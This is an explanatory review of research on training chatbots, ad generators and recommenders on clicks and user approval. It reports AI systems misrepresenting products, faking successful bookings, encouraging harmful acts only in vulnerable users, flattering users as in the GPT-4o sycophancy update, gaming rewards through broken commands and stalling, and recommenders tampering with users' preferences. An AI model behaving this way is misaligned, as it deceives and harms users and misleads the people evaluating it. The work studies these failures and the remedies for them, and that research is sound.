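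From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. The click rate was about 3.1% with the imitation model and 3.3% with AdLlama, a relative rise of 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%, p = 0.03). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts, though not more adverts.

The study shows that training on clicks works on real people at scale, but it did not measure whether the adverts were misleading, so we don't know how the training affected their truthfulness. Its outcomes were clicks, views, and the numbers of adverts and versions. The limitations Jiang and colleagues discuss include creativity, tone and the variety of adverts on the platform. They chose clicks over purchases because purchases are rarer and therefore noisier, but a click on a false promise counts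 as a success even if the person then leaves in disgust.

One safeguard was that no suggestion ran unless an advertiser selected it. A shop owner knows her stock and may refuse to advertise a sale that doesn't exist. But she also wants clicks, and may not check every rewording of her ad closely.

AdLlama trained on one batch of old results. An Alibaba model learns from tests of its own proposals, which is closer to a full experiment loop. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren et al., 2025) describes how the model writes product titles, tests them on shoppers and trains on those that beat the human-written title. An early version trained on 50,000 wins beat the human titles only 42.1% of the time, because many of the wins were flukes on products with few views. The researchers then ran each test twice in parallel and gave half weight to titles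 that didn't win both times. They also gave the model better examples to imitate. Since late 2024, its titles have raised click rates by 1.11% compared with the human-written ones.

### Simulated buyers and Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured both sales and honesty, but with simulated buyers. The "bargain" is giving up good behavior for competitive success.

The experiment started with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion weights. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for each of 1,024 Amazon electronics products and was told to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated customers, who each read two pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one pitch. Each customer had a short biography, and one example was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

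El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains only on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning it wrote before that pitch. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. The trained models then wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o judged whether each pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 18 of the 20 pitches checked.

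| Model and training method | Wins against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14% |

Misrepresentation rose in every row, but from a low base. The largest relative rise, 57%, was from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama's larger rise was from about 23 pitches to 27.

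The evidence that training increases misrepresentation is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose in all four of these comparisons too, and the largest rise was for Llama with text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%. Increases in all eight comparisons would be surprising if training had no effect, although the comparisons are not independent, because each untrained model is the baseline for two methods.

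There is less evidence that the model sells more because it deceives. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its sales barely changed. With the second set of customers, its win rate under text feedback reached 57.8%, while misrepresentation rose by only 6%. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

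Deception may instead be a by-product of learning to write livelier text. The untrained model's pitch for a sports watch case did not mention the material. After training with text feedback, the model praised the case's soft and flexible silicone, which the product description never mentions. A concrete detail makes a better pitch, and neither the simulated customers nor the training method checked whether it was true.

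El and Zou also trained the models to write campaign statements and social media posts. In both tasks they counted a text as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source. Qwen's disinformation rate in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with text feedback. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post reported 80. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts became more popular with the simulated users. With the second audience, disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The effect of training for popularity on a model's honesty depends on the model, the audience and the kind of text.

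El and Zou partly addressed the concern about simulated buyers by testing the pitches on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama model and one from Llama after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% it won among simulated customers. The reported p-value overstates the certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, but the match suggests that developers may be able to train sales models less expensively by using simulated customers.

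The same check provides little evidence about deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, so participants must have preferred the trained model's writing mostly for other reasons. They also risked no money and never received a product that could disappoint them.

### Real customers walk away

Simulated customers may also reward the wrong tactics. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared them with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of the customers were parents looking for a match for their child, and 793 of the customers paid. At several points in a sample of the conversations, a language model received the real exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message.

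The simulation was accurate for people who eventually bought, but those who did not buy resisted in 25.1% of their real messages and only 13.5% of the simulated ones. For example, a real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked about the price.

Simulated customers differed most from real ones after sales pressure. After a pitch, real customers seemed to be considering the purchase 45% of the time and simulated customers 75% of the time. After a neutral question, there was almost no difference. Telling the simulator that customers could lose interest removed most of the average error, but the simulator then made eventual buyers too resistant. The results depend on a language model's classification of all the messages, and they come from an unusual market, matchmaking for one's children. If they hold elsewhere, training a sales agent on simulated customers would teach it to push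 harder than real sales justify.

### Approval from two users in a hundred

In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of sales (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations before the next round. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all cases.

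They built four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed where they could not see it. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and gave better ratings later if they did. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
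- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then changed the mix of users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to treat everyone else properly.

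Training on user approval can reward harmful advice even when only a small minority of users approve of it. Suppose that two users in a hundred give a thumbs-up only when the chatbot encourages their harmful plan, and the other 98 only when it gives sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and encouraging everyone gets two. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets all 100, whereas a single checkout page shown to every visitor can't be targeted this way. The chatbot loses one thumbs-up for each sensible user it mistakenly encourages, so targeting still raises the total as long as more than half of the users it singles out belong to the minority.

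Harm of this kind is hard to find. The average rating rises slightly, which looks like an improvement, and someone who read 30 random conversations would have about a 55% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users, and it scored no differently than before training.

### Remedies that helped and backfired

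Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely decreased. The chatbot's scores on the standard tests improved, so they overstated how much safer it had become.

They then had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, and a user would find it harder to recognise than a missing ticket.

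In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable substitute. When the researchers let one of the therapy chatbots reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

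### Were the users built to be exploited?

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and then found that the chatbot behaved badly. Training makes a model do more of what earns reward, so the overall direction of the result is unsurprising. The researchers concede that the setting with first-time risks is unrealistic.

The paper defends its use of simulated users by arguing that only a small minority of real users need to resemble them for the results to hold. Some people do reward agreement, or rate a conversation before they see its consequences. In the booking setting, users don't need to be gullible, because anyone who can't see that a booking failed may thank an assistant that reports success.

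Several findings also could not have been predicted from the users' instructions, including that a few rounds of a simple training method would overcome the model's safety training and that a filter against lying would produce a subtler way of avoiding bad ratings. The targeting of vulnerable users was partly built in, because the researchers gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible, which made them easier to recognise. But the chatbot still learned to target them when the backgrounds left out this hint.

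The experiment cannot show how often real users reward harm, or how strong that signal would be among millions of ordinary ratings. Later work suggests that simulation exaggerates some of the problem. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users flatter less than the models they talk to, while simulated users flatter more. A chatbot that learns from simulated users may therefore receive approval too easily.

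The same basic result appears in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which reports that training models only to persuade can lead them to misbehave without being instructed to, and that safeguards can reduce this misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

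All of these experiments used fairly short exchanges. Williams and colleagues trained over one or two turns because training over as many as ten was unstable. Systems that plan over many steps raise separate problems.

### Training on real people's reactions

Meta ran a live experiment similar to the one Williams and colleagues simulated. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

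| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts from users. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

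The strangest change was that the chatbot with the highest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason and answered gibberish with one farewell after another. Users often send a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one, and the chatbot learned to exploit this. The behavior was more silly than sinister, but a company that expected training on approval to make users stay longer would have been looking for the wrong problem.

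Replies became more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People in those conversations may have felt better supported, or the chatbot may have told them what they wanted to hear. The number of hearts could rise in either case. Users also gave hearts to very few replies, yet those hearts changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone.

Real users can be a better check on a model when they can test its output. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. They argue that people trying to get work done tend to notice cheating that a simulation might miss. In one live test, users kept slightly more of the model's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

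Even so, Composer learned two ways to game its reward. It learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company had been discarding those cases instead of counting them as failures. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Staff noticed and corrected both. A person who receives flattering advice about a marriage cannot test it the way a programmer can test code by running it.

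### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

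The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This account doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence of cause, because its versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Still, the two cases are consistent with each other, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for a model that fuelled anger. If the ratings did cause the problem, it was a case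 of instrumental manipulation that exploited people's wish to hear that they are right.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with tone and style than with flattery. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured it. The company gave the favourable metrics more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

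The A/B test was a weak check because the update had trained the model to earn better user ratings, and OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in these tests. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in such a test.

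## Personalised systems that learn to change the user

A shop that tests checkout pages, or a company that trains a model on clicks, looks for what works on people as they are. Software that serves the same person every day can also improve its metrics by changing what that person wants. For instance, a news app can predict a reader's behaviour more easily once she cares mainly about one subject, and the articles it chooses may help narrow her interests. An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them.

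Almost any recommendation may shift someone's tastes a little. The larger worry is a system that gets more reward by causing the shift. Whether it does depends on how far into the future its reward extends.

### From one best page to a plan for each person

An ordinary A/B test or bandit finds the one variant that works best across all visitors. Suppose half of a shop's visitors are in a hurry and half are patient. A false countdown raises the conversion rate of hurried visitors from 5% to 8%, but lowers that of patient visitors, who notice the trick, from 5% to 4%. The countdown page converts 6% of all visitors and the honest page 5%, so everyone gets the countdown.

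A contextual bandit learns which variant works on whom. Before choosing a page, it receives the context, which is whatever the company knows about the visitor, such as the device, the hour and past purchases. It mostly shows the page that seems best for visitors with that context and, like an ordinary bandit, occasionally tries another. If the context reveals who is in a hurry, only hurried visitors get the countdown, and the overall conversion rate rises to 6.5%. The visitors most likely to recognise the trick and complain no longer see it. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues similarly gave harmful encouragement only to the 2% who rewarded it.

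A contextual bandit still scores each choice by the immediate response. Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error how to act in each situation, can also count what happens later. It maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first visit, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, as with the bandit.

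An example with two visits shows the difference. A reader clicks on gardening articles 50% of the time and on articles meant to provoke outrage 40% of the time. If the app shows her an outrage article on her first visit, she becomes more interested in them and clicks on the next one 70% of the time.

| First visit | Second visit | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening (50%) | Gardening (50%) | 1.0 |
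| Outrage (40%) | Outrage (70%) | 1.1 |

The contextual bandit picks gardening on the first visit because it maximises clicks on that visit alone, and gardening has a 50% chance of a click against 40% for outrage. Reinforcement learning picks outrage whenever 0.4 + 0.7γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true for any γ above 0.5. This choice yields 0.1 fewer expected clicks on the first visit and 0.2 more on the second. If the outrage article had no effect on her tastes, gardening would have the higher expected reward at every value of γ, so the additional reward from outrage comes entirely from changing her tastes.

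The bandit can also do harm. If one of its occasional trials happens to show her an outrage article, it will then find that she clicks on such articles 70% of the time and keep showing them, so it gains clicks from a change it had no incentive to cause.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why short-sighted systems are not a general solution, despite this apparent advantage. A system that counts only today's clicks will choose clickbait, even though it reduces trust later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it. The paper notes that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

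A longer horizon also gives a system more time to make up the reward it loses while changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which a user has two possible sets of tastes and cannot change back. If the average reward is higher after the change than the best achievable without it, a system that maximises total reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change. Suppose that winning over the reader in the example meant losing ten clicks instead of a tenth of one. At a gain of a fifth of a click per visit, the system would still make up the loss after fifty visits.

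### How retraining can restore the incentive

An engineer might make a recommender short-sighted to keep it from learning to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this protection can fail when a second process selects among short-sighted learners.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. A recommender can change who uses the service, for example by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, or it can change what the remaining users like. Either change can raise its accuracy even if it gets no better at predicting the original users. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not.

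They built a very simple test to see what reveals a hidden incentive. At each step, an agent either cooperates or defects. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A short-sighted agent should always defect, because the gain arrives too late to count.

Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each agent still learned only from its immediate reward. Agents that happened to cooperate had higher scores at copying time, so cooperation spread.

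The effect appeared even when the copying took place after every step and so had the same short time horizon as the agents. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so receives the point for that cooperation just as the selection happens. A short-sighted version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed in a similar way without any outer selection. It kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

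They also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that users became more interested in any topic the recommender put at the top, and that users who liked the top article became more loyal. Some shift was therefore inevitable, and they tested whether selection increased it. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Selection increased the shift only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so the problem may go unnoticed until a system performs well.

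A company's experiment loop, such as the one YouTube's reward-writing agents run, is much like this outer selection. Returning users stay on the same version throughout an A/B test, so a recommender that makes them more predictable in the first week can get extra clicks from them in the third, even if its training rewards only the next click. In practice, this depends on whether users' tastes change enough during a test to be detectable above the noise, which the toy experiments cannot show.

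Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment, whereas a normal A/B test keeps each learner with the same copy. If one learner gives up immediate reward to change its users, another learner gets the later benefit. This reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level in most versions of the simple test, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

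### User tampering

A causal influence diagram shows how a system's decisions can affect its reward. Squares stand for decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow means that the first item can affect the second. If the arrows lead from a decision through a circle to a reward, the system may be able to gain reward by controlling what that circle stands for.

In a diagram of how a recommender earns its reward, the intended route runs from the recommendation to the user's click to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that an accurate diagram must also include the user's opinions, which the system cannot observe. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because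 his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Including these opinions adds a second route to the diagram, from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the reward.

User tampering means using this second route. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations could not change users. The recommender does not need malice or an internal plan to meet this definition. The definition is hard to apply to a real platform because nobody can retrain the system on people whose opinions never change.

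Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated users whose behaviour they had specified. It made 30 recommendations in a row to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing a post from the opposing side made users on the left or right more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

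With left-wing users, the recommender learned a strategy in three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on but which strengthened their attachment to the left.
3. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts and collected the clicks.

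It did the reverse with right-wing users. It simply showed centrists what they liked, since nothing it showed them would change their tastes. The same phases appeared with users whose starting tastes were not in its training.

The recommender learned by itself that annoying people first increased its reward, but the researchers had built that effect into the simulation. They based the polarising effect on work by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Other field experiments that increased such exposure have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans also used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. Companies mostly use deep versions, based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The experiment therefore shows that tampering is the best strategy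 in this simulation, but it is much weaker evidence of how easily a commercial system would find that strategy.

A crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a safer strategy was available. The result is also mildly encouraging, since a company in this position could give up tampering and lose little reward. However, the comparison is imperfect because random recommendations also polarise some users by chance.

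### Forecasting and penalising shifts

To avoid changing its users in bad ways, a company needs to forecast how a new recommender would change them and decide which changes are bad. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) attempts both.

Their forecast starts from ordinary logs of the lists users saw and the items they chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. A separate formula, the choice model, uses these preferences and the next list to predict what she will choose. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the logged ones. The researchers can then have a new recommender pick a list, use the network and choice model to predict the user's choice, add that choice to her history and repeat. This forecasts how her preferences would develop under a recommender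 that no real person has used.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Trained on 7,500 recorded histories of ten steps each, the method estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the exact rules governing the users. Its estimates were still reasonably good when the choice model was somewhat wrong.

Carroll and colleagues judge the forecasts by comparing them with "safe shifts", changes that they have some reason to trust, rather than by defining a bad shift. They treat large departures from the safe shifts as suspect. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by how preferences would develop if the recommender chose at random.

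They then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores. The first measures the user's engagement with the items she chose, judged by her preferences at the time. The other two estimate how engaging she would have found the same items if her preferences had stayed as they were at the start, or if they had developed naturally. A system that turns a music lover into a gambling enthusiast and then shows her casinos does well on the first score but badly on the other two.

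| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty got the most engagement and drove users towards a single set of tastes. Judged by their initial preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. With the penalty, their tastes stayed much closer to both safe shifts.

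Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that the paper describes as slight. Few companies would accept that voluntarily. It also leaves the penalised system below the plain short-sighted one, which defeats the commercial purpose of planning ahead. The large improvement in the summed score is less impressive because the penalised system was trained on that score.

The results in the table assume perfect knowledge of the users. When Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated users built from the logs alone, the penalty still worked, raising the true summed score from 3.36 to 15.52. But the forecast put the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than double the true figure. It ranked the two systems correctly but made the worse one look much safer than it was. A company that used such a forecast to decide whether a recommender was safe enough could therefore approve a bad one.

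The researchers also designed this world so that users with certain tastes would choose more predictably, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users towards those tastes. They acknowledge that not every real setting will have this property.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Penalising a system for changing its users can give it an incentive to prevent them from changing. For example, it might keep showing a teenager content about a hobby they are outgrowing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reward for changing users instead of penalising the change.

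"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it by deliberate influence, as with political beliefs. A path-specific objective counts all of an action's effects on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part of the causal diagram. To compute it, the designer replaces the user's future preferences with those she would have had after some default action.

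In the example of the two visits, suppose the default is a gardening article. The outrage article still scores 0.4 on the first visit. For the second visit, the calculation uses the reader's original tastes, so the best available score is 0.5 and the total is at most 0.9. Gardening totals 1.0, so the system chooses it. If an election later gets her interested in angry politics, the system can respond, because it checks her actual tastes before each new choice.

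Farquhar and colleagues tried this in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They compared three defaults: preferences frozen at the start, preferences that follow a simple rule, and preferences under a random recommender. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time.

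Interests still drifted, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even a completely random recommender changes them. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its undirected side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They think political preferences might be fairly stable, because people are already influenced from many directions. But they note that stability would fail if the content that most interests someone today also happens to radicalise them. An accurate recommender would then radicalise them even though it has no incentive to do so.

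Experiments alone cannot measure these path-specific effects over more than one step. An A/B test can show what happened to users who saw outrage articles, but not how those users would have clicked later if the articles had changed everything except their tastes. A designer has to estimate this from a simulation or from assumptions about how people change.

### Is there a neutral baseline?

Safe shifts and path-specific objectives both compare the user with a version of herself that the system did not influence. One objection is that no such version exists. Even a random recommender exposes people to whatever is in the catalogue, so if most of it is junk, a taste for junk will count as natural development.

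Ashton and Franklin object that even a perfect estimate of natural development would be the wrong standard, because people welcome some changes that would not happen naturally. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. He would welcome a recommender that gradually taught him to enjoy them, but a penalty on unnatural shifts would discourage it from doing so. They suggest that a system could ask for consent before recommending something likely to change a person, much as film ratings warn viewers. They concede that a system might avoid this safeguard by changing what people want to want.

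The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues models the problem mathematically. In its main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximises the sum of these scores will therefore convert him if it has three or more steps.

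Other standards also go wrong. If the system uses only Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone when he starts out as a sceptic. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist and later recovers, the same rule leads the system to draw him back in. If it uses only his final preferences, it is free to change him into someone easy to please. A stricter standard permits only policies that every possible version of Bob would find at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in this example the only such policy is to do nothing.

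Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. They also point out that we cannot tell from the numbers which Bob is right. If the story were changed so that the influence helped him, the mathematics would stay the same, but most people would side with the later Bob.

I would not conclude from this that every baseline is equally bad.

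A recommender needs a much better defence if it drives users away from their initial tastes, from how they would probably have developed without it, and from what they say they want to become than if it fails only one of these tests. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

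### What experiments on real users have found

A feed can show an angry reader more of the angry content she already responds to, or it can make her angrier than she would otherwise have become. Amplification of an existing taste is visible in the feed's content, but detecting a change in the person requires an experiment that measures people afterwards.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) provide good evidence of amplification in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. The users then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

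| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the engagement feed angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological one. The effects on readers were smaller. The last row matters most for the argument about metrics. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, but it chose political tweets that they were less likely to say they wanted.

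When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Twitter's recommendations had helped to shape whom people followed, so the chronological feed is not a neutral standard either.

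The audit recorded how people felt straight after reading each tweet, so it cannot show lasting change. The largest early evidence on lasting change comes from experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting users to chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but Milli and colleagues report that the experiment found no significant effect on hostility between the parties over a period of up to three months. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises two related experiments. One showed people fewer reshared posts and the other showed them less content from like-minded sources, and neither changed their political attitudes.

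These results count against the idea that feeds quickly remake people's politics, but they have two limitations. First, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so opposing effects may have cancelled out. Second, the participants had already used the ranked feeds, and switching a feed off may not undo its earlier effects.

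A later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active US users in 2023 (sample size from Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*). *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* reports that users who moved from a chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranked feed off did not have a matching effect in the opposite direction.

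The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was gone. This could explain why the 2020 experiments found so little. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, adds that people's opinions on current issues changed but their party identification did not.

This is evidence that a feed can change people as well as reflect them. But the experiment doesn't show user tampering, which would require that X's algorithm promoted these posts in order to make users easier to engage later. The algorithm may have promoted conservative posts simply because they earned more clicks at the time. A direct test would need to compare two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead their reward extends, and none of these field experiments made that comparison.

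Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied how much people saw of one kind of content instead of changing the whole feed. For a week in the summer of 2024, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence. One experiment pushed these posts far down the feed, and a second added more of them. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

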